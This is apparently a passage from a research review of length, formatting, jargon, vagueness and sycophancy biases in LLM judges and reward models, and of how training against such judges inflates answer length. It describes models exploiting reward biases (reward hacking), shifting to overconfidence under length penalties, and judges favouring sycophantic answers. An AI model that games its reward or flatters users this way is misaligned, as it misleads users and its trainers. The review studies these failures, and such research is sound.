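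DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements. But that figure compares the shortest and longest of five responses to the same question, and a response may be long because the model was already confused. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy on this task hardly changed. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both setups, which is better evidence that the additional reasoning lowered it. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information in the questions.

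The calculation at the start of this section predicts harm on these counting questions, because the first impression is almost always right. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline on harder material in *Lost in the Noise*, where they added irrelevant text to 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question. With irrelevant text in the prompt, accuracy was lower when models reasoned for longer. Training helped a little. With an unrelated chat history, reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers raised a small Qwen3 model's score from 34.8 to 39.2, and adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 40.8.

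None of those 11 datasets asks a model to judge answers. Researchers have varied the amount of reasoning in judging tasks too, but they measured accuracy there, not sensitivity to padding or stray remarks:

- Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark answers to 600 difficult questions at low and medium effort. The setting affected neither accuracy nor leniency. The judges had the verified answers in front of them and were right 96.5% of the time, so there was little left to improve.
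- In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as much reasoning at its high setting and still agreed with the reference grades on 84% of 200 proofs. For GPT-OSS-120B, going from minimal to maximum effort raised agreement from 72% to 84%.
- *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges of clinical notes. High effort raised the score from 0.546 to 0.669 with one prompt, but added only 0.013 to the 0.635 that the best handwritten prompt achieved without reasoning.

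More reasoning seems to help weak judges but do little for those that already judge well. It's unclear whether it also makes strong judges more distractible, because these judging studies didn't vary the amount of reasoning while testing padded answers or irrelevant remarks.

Anyone who runs that experiment will have to check how much the judge actually reasons. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made forced choices at several effort levels, with its other reasoning settings at their defaults. Even at maximum effort, it reasoned on only 21.8% of the choices.

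## Has the preference for length given way to a preference for features that go with it?

A judge can ignore repetition and still give too much credit for what longer answers usually contain, such as more claims, lists and technical wording. If newer judges do this, they have improved less than the fall in length bias suggests, because they still pick many of the same weaker answers for a different reason.

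A little notation turns this into a claim that evidence could refute. For two answers, let $q$ be the difference in quality, $\ell$ the difference in length and $d$ the difference in one correlate of length, say the number of claims. Suppose the judge's log-odds of preferring the first answer are proportional to

$$q + \gamma\ell + \delta d,$$

where $\gamma$ is a bonus for length itself and $\delta$ is a bonus for claims beyond what they add to quality. If each unit of length usually brings $\rho$ units of claims, length earns a total undeserved bonus of $\gamma + \rho\delta$ in ordinary answers.

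A test with repetitive padding measures only $\gamma$. An older judge might have $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, and a newer one $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 0.6$. The newer judge would show no bias on the padding test, but with $\rho = 0.5$ the total bonus would be 0.3 for both.

The preference has shifted if $\gamma$ fell from one generation of judges to the next while $\delta$ held steady or grew. If $\delta$ fell too, the judges became more robust. If readers value the additional claims as much as the judge does, the claims belong in $q$ and the judge's preference for them is not a bias.

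A full test needs pairs of responses that differ in length but not in content, and other pairs that differ in one feature that tends to accompany length but not in length itself. For example, an experimenter could pair a prose text with the same text as a bulleted list, or one thorough explanation with several brief remarks of the same total length. People and LLM judges of different strengths and ages would all have to judge these pairs, with the human judgments showing how much credit each feature deserves. The closest studies each do part of this.

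### Rewritten answers and human votes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Judges compared the two rewrites, so that both would have the side effects of rewriting.

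Three people also voted on each pair. The table compares their majority choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models chose it (%) | People chose it (%) | Reward models disagreed with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1 | 33.7 | 26 to 44 |
| Structure | 89.5 | about the same | 12.6 |
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 | over 50 |
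| Vagueness | about 61 | lower | over 50 |
| Sycophancy | under 50 | about 50 | 40.6 |

(The range for length follows from the other figures and the reported average disagreement of 39.4%.)

The reward models preferred lists, but so did people, which is a good reason not to call every preference for structure a bias. The case for bias is stronger with jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer more than twice as often as people did, and on those pairs they agreed with people no more often than chance.

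Unlike the reward models, the three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. They chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people were evenly split and the reward models leaned slightly the other way. So a result for reward models doesn't carry over to LLM judges, even on identical pairs.

The rewriting changed more than length, which weakens the length result. The prompt told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and "change \*nothing\* else", but in the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds mentions of jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a fall in cortisol. These are new claims, so the test measures a mixture of $\gamma$ and $\delta$.

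People also hardly agreed with one another about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as 1 and a split vote as two thirds, so three people flipping coins would average 0.75. The raters averaged 0.72 on length. If raters lean towards the shorter answer but otherwise choose at random, a second panel would disagree with the first on about 45% of pairs, so it would match the first panel no better than the reward models did. The difference in overall preference (60% against 34%) is therefore more informative than the disagreement rate.

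The vagueness pairs are the best evidence for the hypothesis. The raters agreed much more often on these (0.86). The prompt specified two answers of roughly equal length, so a judge that chose the vague one was probably rewarding breadth. In one pair, the question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred the specific answer, which discusses particular language models and how to adapt them, to the vague one, which covers topics such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges".

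The result has two weaknesses. Three of the paper's authors rated these pairs, and they knew what the study was about. The vague answer in that example is also organised under labels, so a preference for structure could explain part of the result.

### The more informative answer, even when the image contradicts it

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* studies judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one case, a photograph shows a park bench and the question asks for the name of the park. One answer states that the name isn't visible, while the other gives an invented name and claims it is inscribed on the bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answers that the image doesn't show one.

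To measure this, the study had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. In two samples of 100 pairs, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time. The informativeness bias is the difference between the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer and its accuracy when they preferred the other one. The length gap in the last column is the same calculation with the longer answer in place of the more informative one.

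| Judge | More informative answer better (%) | Less informative answer better (%) | Informativeness gap | Gap at equal length | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 44.6 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 33.7 | 9.9 |

People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs, so the judges' overall accuracy was still above 65%. When the study balanced the two kinds of pair, accuracy dropped to about 55%, close to guessing, because the judges did well on one kind and badly on the other. GPT-4o, for example, scored 85.3% when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, which averages to 55.8%.

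Errors in the human labels can't plausibly explain a gap this large, though they can produce gaps of this kind even when a judge is unbiased, as with Saito and colleagues' measure. About 80% of the labels in that group would have to be wrong for an unbiased judge that is right 90% of the time to agree with people on only 26% of pairs, and the study had already corrected the errors it found by hand.

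Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the hypothesis well, with a small length gap and an informativeness gap four times as large. To separate the two preferences, the study had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition until the lengths were within five words of each other. Matching the lengths shrank the informativeness gap by about a quarter for GPT-4o and a sixth for Gemini. The padding may have counted against the less informative answer, though, since that was usually the shorter one and some judges penalize repetition. The true gap at equal length could therefore be smaller, especially for those judges.

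The paper calls informativeness bias the root cause of length bias, but its data show only that the two overlap. However, Hu and colleagues had reached a view similar to the paper's about GPT-4 in 2024, using their measure of information mass.

Some of the preference may come from the prompt, which listed accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria for judges to consider. The study counts the last four as informativeness. The prompt encourages judges to weight all five criteria equally, which is a bad way to judge because they would often choose a detailed wrong answer over a plain right one.

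The judges also made little use of the images. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and made every judge favour informative answers more. This resembles the toy calculation, in which a judge that can't assess quality relies on something that usually goes with it. When GPT-4o was asked to correct both answers against the image before comparing them, its accuracy on pairs where the less informative answer was better rose from 26.3% to 45.3%. Text-only judges may do better without such help, because they can often check a claim against what they know.

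### The same content in Markdown and in prose

Formatting is easier to isolate. *Judging the Judges* gave its five judges 50 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown with headers, bullets and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the Markdown version. The table lists the judges roughly by release date, with their elaboration scores from the same study.

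| Judge | Preference for elaboration | Preference for Markdown | Chose Markdown in the 30 pairs people judged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97 |

Human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred Markdown, although it slightly favoured the shorter answer when the longer one merely elaborated. Across the five judges, the correlation between the length and Markdown scores is only about 0.27, so one preference predicts the other poorly.

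The human baseline is only 60 votes from two people, one of them the paper's author. They chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs. The study excluded a third volunteer, who picked "Response 1" every time. The true human rate could plausibly be 70%, which would make Llama's 73% unremarkable but still leave the two Gemini models well above it. In Arena's much larger set of human votes, formatting also had little effect once the regression included length.

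A preference for Markdown can be reasonable, and the judges' preference varied by task. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored +1.00, meaning they chose Markdown every time. In creative writing, where a bulleted story would be odd, they scored +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). The judges seem to have some sense of where formatting helps. But always choosing Markdown for maths, when the content is the same, is hard to defend as a judgment of readability.

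The prompt affected the preference for Markdown too. When asked for step-by-step analysis, Claude's Markdown score fell from +0.68 to +0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.76 to +0.60. Claude's length score rose by 0.18, while Gemini's didn't change. Claude's rise might mean that one bias replaced another, but it could easily be chance, because each length score is based on only 50 pairs.

### Searching beyond the known biases

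These studies test features that researchers already suspected. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. The search starts from seven known biases, including length. A "teacher" model, usually Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of these biases. The judge under study then picks an answer and explains its choice. When the judge is wrong, it has to elaborate on its explanation, and the teacher names the bias in that elaboration.

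The teacher then adds the new bias to the worse answers in JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs each have an objectively correct answer. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the original pairs, the bias joins the list and the search continues, for up to four rounds.

The search found several features that correlate with length. For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, adding elaboration to the worse answer raised the error rate by 10.1 points, while adding length raised it by 6.8. Adding explanation raised it by 8.4 points, numbers by 4.2 and formatting by 3.9. Apparent substance misled this judge at least as much as length did.

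The search found fewer biases in larger models, with 48 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 27 in the 7-billion version and 19 in the 14-billion version. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger judges are more stable. But the search starts from pairs that the judge gets wrong, and a worse judge provides more of them. The search also counted any increase in errors as confirmation of a bias, with no allowance for chance. For example, it listed "moral licensing" as a bias of Qwen3-8B because errors rose by 0.4 points, or two or three pairs.

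The average effect of a confirmed bias, by contrast, grew with model size, from 4.5 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 4.7 for the middle one and 10.1 for the largest. The smallest was already close to guessing, so a bias had less room to add errors. Neither trend is strong evidence about whether larger judges are less biased.

The lists also contain near-opposites. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the teacher confirmed both "complexity bias" and "simplification bias", and both "elaboration bias" and a "clarity bias" towards concise answers. These labels may describe a weak judge's rationalizations more than separate preferences.

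Length itself probably explains much of the rewrites' effect. In a check on RewardBench, rewriting the worse answers lengthened them from 183 tokens to 241 and raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. After Lai and colleagues cut the answers back to about their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Mistral 7B's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the key factor, because the error rates stayed slightly higher than before the rewrites.

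Their results suggest the reverse, since most of the increase disappeared. But cutting an answer short can remove its conclusion, which makes it easier to reject. Answers rewritten only for length and then cut back the same way had error rates of 24.6% for Llama and 29.9% for Mistral, and the other biases added 3.3 and 6.2 points to those rates. This is some evidence of an effect beyond length, but it is small compared with the roughly 20 points that the full rewrites added.

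To test stronger judges, Lai and colleagues built JudgeBench-Pro from ten biases found in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The new wrong answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals, so a simple preference for length should have little effect.

| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench (%) | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 | 1.8 |
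| Kimi K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 | 2.0 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

GPT-4o did far worse than guessing on JudgeBench-Pro. But the benchmark keeps only pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders, so it would be harder than JudgeBench even if the added biases had no effect. Every judge's error rate rose by a similar factor, as one might expect from selecting difficult pairs. Annotators checked that bias explained Qwen3-32B's mistakes, but this is hard to establish by reading a pair. Comparing the judges' errors on these pairs with their errors on the original versions would show how much the added biases contributed.

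Doubao, a strong judge, judges most of these pairs correctly, so getting better at ignoring filler doesn't inevitably lead a judge to prefer apparent detail.

### Did these preferences grow as length bias fell?

Together, the results are good evidence that a judge can resist one kind of length and still overvalue formatting or breadth, but they don't establish that one preference replaced the other. Judges may have favored lists and detail just as much in 2023, when their preference for plain length was more obvious and attracted more attention.

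If the preference had really shifted, judges with less length bias would also tend to have more bias toward some other feature. Among the five judges in the vision-language study with published figures for both length and informativeness gaps, those with smaller length gaps instead tended to have smaller informativeness gaps too (a correlation of about 0.7). Five judges are too few to settle the question, and the one with the smallest informativeness gap, Phi-4-multimodal, is also a weak judge.

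The preference for formatting is the most likely to have grown. In *Judging the Judges*, the Markdown scores rise with release date, from +0.10 for GPT-4o to between +0.68 and +0.76 for the three models from 2025. But these judges come from four companies, so differences between companies could also explain the rise. The study also ran GPT-4o in 2025 without specifying a fixed version, so OpenAI may have updated the model between its release and the test.

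Zhou and colleagues test a wider range of judges, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for 12 biases, including length, attractive formatting, citations and needless specifics. Sensitivity to length fell steeply between those two judges, and the pooled rates imply that average sensitivity to the other 11 biases also fell, from roughly a third to a tenth. This favours a general gain in robustness over a shift from length to related features. However, guessing could account for much of GPT-3.5's rate, and the average includes biases unrelated to length, such as position and gender.

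Only two of the studies discussed here include judges from both 2024 and 2026. Norman and colleagues measured length but none of the features that go with it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that the 2026 judges penalised invented citations, which make an answer look more detailed and which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. The undeserved credit for this one feature therefore disappeared along with the credit for padding. Neither study tested the 2026 judges on needless lists or broad but true remarks, which, unlike invented citations, contain no falsehood for a judge to detect.

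## Does a small remaining length preference matter when a model is trained against the judge?

A length preference too small to change a leaderboard can still have a large effect in training. A leaderboard judge compares fixed answers, so a slight preference for longer ones shifts the win rates slightly. Training keeps changing the model's answers in whatever way raises the score, and added length is one of the easiest changes.

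The simplest case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an answer of quality $q$ and length $L$ earns a reward of $q + cL$. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is $b$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The ideal result, a standard one that Lamparth and colleagues also use, multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

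$$p_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{q+cL}{b}\right).$$

If length is normally distributed in the starting model, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent of quality, then $q$ has no effect on the new distribution of length:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{cL}{b}\right) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(L-\mu-c\sigma^2/b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

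This is the same bell curve, moved up by $c\sigma^2/b$. With $c = 0.001$ per token, a standard deviation of 150 tokens and $b = 0.05$, the average answer grows by

$$\frac{0.001 \times 150^2}{0.05} = 450 \text{ tokens}.$$

The preference behind this growth is small. If differences in reward are log-odds, as in most reward models, the judge would pick the longer of two equally good answers 150 tokens apart only 54% of the time. But training divides the reward by $b$, which multiplies the model's odds of giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by $e^3$, or about 20.

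The formula doesn't include the judge's accuracy, so a judge that assesses quality more accurately but has the same $c$ adds the same 450 tokens. The scale of the rewards does matter. Doubling every reward doubles the growth in length, as halving $b$ would, even though it leaves every pairwise verdict unchanged.

### Where the assumptions fail

An increase of 450 tokens is three standard deviations, and under a normal curve the starting model writes an answer at least that long about once in 740 tries. The result therefore depends on the far tail, where a normal curve is least likely to fit. If the probability in the tail takes more than 35 tokens to halve, the bonus outweighs the decline and the formula gives no finite average. Only a cap on output length would then stop the growth.

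A judge could also reward extra length up to a point and penalise it beyond that, as some reward models seem to do on grade-school maths. Training would then stop lengthening responses near that point.

Quality and length are rarely independent. If they are jointly normal with covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(q,L)$, the growth becomes

$$\frac{c\sigma^2 + \operatorname{Cov}(q,L)}{b}.$$

If the starting model's better answers tend to be longer, training will rightly lengthen its answers even when $c$ is zero. So longer answers after training don't by themselves show that the judge was biased.

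Finally, the formula describes the end point of training, and real runs usually stop well before it.

### How much answers grew

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from training against a reward model came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against reward models built from three sets of preference data. They then grouped answers into 20-token bands and checked how much the reward had risen within each band. Any remaining gain came from answers moving into longer bands, and so from length.

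They also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length. The last two columns show how often OpenAI models judged each trained model's answers better than the starting model's.

| Preference data | Average length, before → after PPO (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length (%) | Win rate, learned reward (%) | Win rate, length-only reward (%) |
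|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2 | 58 | 56 |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27 | 63 | 64 |

Models trained on the length-only reward did about as well as those trained on the learned rewards. The judges' length bias can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from the model trained on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged empty repetition, so the model had to add description to reach the target length.

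Those reward models were weak by current standards. The one for WebGPT picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. One might have expected a better reward model to solve the problem.

It did not do so in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026). They trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning off, against version 2 of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model. They used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. The "rescaled" rows come from their remedy, described below.

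| Model | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard length (tokens) | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
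| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO made answers about twice as long or longer. Most of the added text seems unnecessary, since the rescaled reward produced equal or better scores at close to the original length.

Yet the same reward model looks nearly unbiased on fixed pairs. In Zhou and colleagues' test, its bias sensitivity rate for length was 15.5%, no more than chance could produce at its level of accuracy. When Lamparth and colleagues had it score 64 answers to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts, the average correlation between score and length within a prompt was only 0.13. A different model wrote those answers, so the correlation in Li and colleagues' run may have been higher. Still, together these results are the best evidence that a length preference too weak to show in a test of verdicts can matter a great deal in training.

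Training against this reward model doesn't always make answers much longer. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against it for 600 steps, and the average answer grew only from 192 tokens to 204. But they cut answers off at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth.

Rubric graders, which score an output against a list of criteria, can cause the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model with a rubric-based reward for its reasoning and a length penalty, and response length stayed stable. When the researchers removed the penalty, responses grew without limit, with no matching gain in correctness. With ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, responses shrank almost to nothing. These responses include the reasoning, so the result may not carry over to ordinary answers.

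None of these runs compares a weak judge with a strong one as the source of reward, so they can't show whether a stronger judge slows the growth. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* uses two judges, but only to evaluate the finished models. Lamparth and colleagues describe the nearest evidence, an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and then optimised a model against each. Under PPO, the rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting model was 0.61, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results. The experiment measured quality with other reward models and did not measure length.

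### Penalties on length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried to counter the length preference by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. On two of their three datasets, the reward then failed to rise during training. On the third, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but they won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO.

Li and colleagues explain why subtraction can go wrong. If the total reward is $R - \lambda L$, a bad answer gains as much from losing 100 tokens as a good one does, so the model can raise its score by writing very little. In their tests, every penalty strength they tried led to a rapid fall in length and a lower task reward. Their remedy multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

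$$R \times \frac{1}{1+\alpha L/\bar L},$$

where $\bar L$ is the average length of the group's answers. With their chosen $\alpha$ of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one half as long keeps 86%. Halving an answer worth 0.9 therefore gains about 0.10, while halving one worth 0.1 gains only 0.01. This works only if rewards are positive, because the factor would otherwise make a long bad answer look less bad. They are positive in these runs because Li and colleagues convert the reward model's scores to a scale from 0 to 1, a step they took to make training more stable. The strength still matters, and with $\alpha = 1$ the answers became much shorter but improved little on the starting model's.

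*SERL* (2025), in which a model learns from its own pairwise judgments, also rewards brevity only in answers that win. It weights each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's, so when a 200-token answer beats a 400-token one, the win counts twice as much as a win over an answer of equal length. But if nothing caps the ratio, a 50-token answer that beats the same 400-token answer gets eight times the weight, which gives the model a strong incentive to leave things out.

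A penalty can also change features other than length. Lamparth and colleagues ran their 3-billion-parameter model with three penalty strengths and four random seeds for each. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer and state its confidence.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Average stated confidence |
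|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 204 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

The strongest length penalty shortened answers by a sixth compared with no penalty and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as reward bias substitution, in which the model stops exploiting length and starts exploiting confidence. They sensibly suggest that this happens because reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores and cutting hedges is an easy way to save tokens.

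The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than the evidence of harm. Confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the new overconfidence came from lost accuracy. The experiment didn't test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in these answers. The penalty may also simply have been too strong. On Zhou and colleagues' pairs, this reward model scored the better answer about 9 points above the worse one on average, so cutting 100 tokens at the highest setting was worth almost as much as replacing a worse answer with a better one.

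The simplest case also predicts side effects, without any new exploit. If length and some feature $f$ are jointly normal in the starting model, subtracting a penalty of $p$ per token changes the average of $f$ by

$$-\frac{p\,\operatorname{Cov}(L,f)}{b}.$$

Features that come with long answers, such as detail, should decrease, and those that come with short answers should increase. But the same formula greatly overestimates the change in length for the run above. The penalty was 0.08 per token and $b$ was 0.02, so even a standard deviation of 10 tokens would imply answers 400 tokens shorter, when they actually became 34 tokens shorter. GRPO normally divides rewards by their spread within each group, and 600 steps may be far from the end point, so the formula is a guide only to the direction of change.

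The direction of a length preference's effect isn't guaranteed. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the penalised runs showed no clear change in how often the model gave way when a user pushed back.

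### Retraining the judge

Developers can try to remove the length preference from the judge instead of penalising length. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the four reward models whose biases they had measured. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to exaggerate that bias, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen answer. Each bias needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs.

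Averaged over the five biases, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But nearly all of the improvement came from two biases:

| Bias | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
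| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The retrained models chose the longer version 15 percentage points less often, which brought them closer to the human raters' overall rate. Their agreement with the raters on individual pairs barely improved, perhaps because the raters hardly agreed with one another about length.

Zhou and colleagues trained their Qwen2.5-7B judge on pairs with added cues, which made it less sensitive to the 12 biases. This training also worked on reward models, for which they varied both the data and the training objective. The standard objective compares the chosen answer with one rejected answer at a time, while the contrastive objective compares it with the original rejected answer and the biased versions together.

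| Training of the Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Accuracy, original pairs (%) | Accuracy, with cues (%) | Bias sensitivity rate, all biases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary pairs | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Contrastive, ordinary pairs | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 |
| Standard, pairs with cues | 75.9 | 77.7 | 14.4 |
| Contrastive, pairs with cues | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |

The data again made most of the difference, but more of it isn't always better. For the judge that writes out a verdict, one pair with a cue for every four ordinary pairs gave a rate of 10.8%. Equal numbers gave 11.9% and lowered agreement with the labels on RMB, a general preference benchmark, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

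The last row of the table also suggests overcorrection, because adding cues made the reward model 5 points more accurate. If a reward model has learned to penalize long answers, $c$ is negative, and training against it would make answers too short as readily as a positive $c$ would make them too long. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained a model against their improved judges, so it's unknown whether such a model's answers would have stayed at a sensible length.

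### Why fixed pairs can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can determine whether a remaining length preference matters in training. In their example, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the fix removes length. Only the starting model varies, while the reward model, the fix and the test answers stay the same, so every benchmark score does too. Removing length raises the trained model's quality by $0.5/b$ if length and quality have a covariance of −0.5 in the starting model's answers, and lowers it by the same amount if the covariance is +0.5.

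The problem appeared in practice when reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, a substitute for training that takes less compute. One published remedy fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the corrected scores favoured shorter answers more strongly than the original scores had favoured longer ones.

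Removing a length direction from the reward model's activations worked better. This is the fix described earlier for expanded maths answers, and it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models. Four of the models then chose answers that beat their original choices in 51.5% to 54.4% of length-controlled comparisons. The Allen Institute's model chose worse answers after the fix, winning 46.2% of comparisons.

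Lamparth and colleagues recommend training briefly against a corrected judge, from at least two starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.
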